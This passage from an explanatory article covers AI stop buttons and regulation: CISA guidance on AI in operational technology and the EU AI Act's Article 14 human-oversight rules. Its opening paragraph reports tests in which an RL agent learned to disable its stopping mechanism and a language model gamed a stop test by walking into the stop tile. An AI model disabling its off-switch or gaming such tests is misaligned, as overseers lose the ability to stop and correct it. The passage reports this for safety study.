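A stop button also has to be one the agent can't disable. In another test by Leike and colleagues, an agent had a 50% chance of being stopped on its way to a goal, but could first take a detour to disable the stopping mechanism. One of their two RL agents learned to take the detour. The other did not, because its learning method made it indifferent to interruptions. In Çağatan and Zhao's version, one language model scored well because it treated the tile that stops the agent as an object to collect and walked into it. A good score on such a test therefore doesn't prove that an agent accepts being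 stopped.

### What the rules require

CISA and eight partner agencies published non-binding guidance on 3 December 2025 for using AI in operational technology, the hardware and software that run physical equipment. Its four principles are to understand AI, assess whether there is a good case for using it in a plant, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafe mechanisms. CISA also notes that plants typically use predictive models close to the equipment and language models in business systems, sometimes on data exported from the plant. If owners kept that separation, most would not have to protect a command line that can reach a chiller.

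The EU's AI Act is binding, but its oversight rules for critical infrastructure do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved their start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the same new date.

Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware that they may trust it too much, override its output, and stop it safely. Companies that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

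The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A controller that only saves energy or a coding agent at a car rental firm may fall outside this definition. The law firm Cooley notes that the July amendment also clarified parts of the Act's scope, so an owner needs to check the amended text.

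Article 14 sets no minimum share of dangerous actions that an overseer must catch. A company could therefore provide the training, authority and stop button, and still have reviewers who approve most of the dangerous commands they see.
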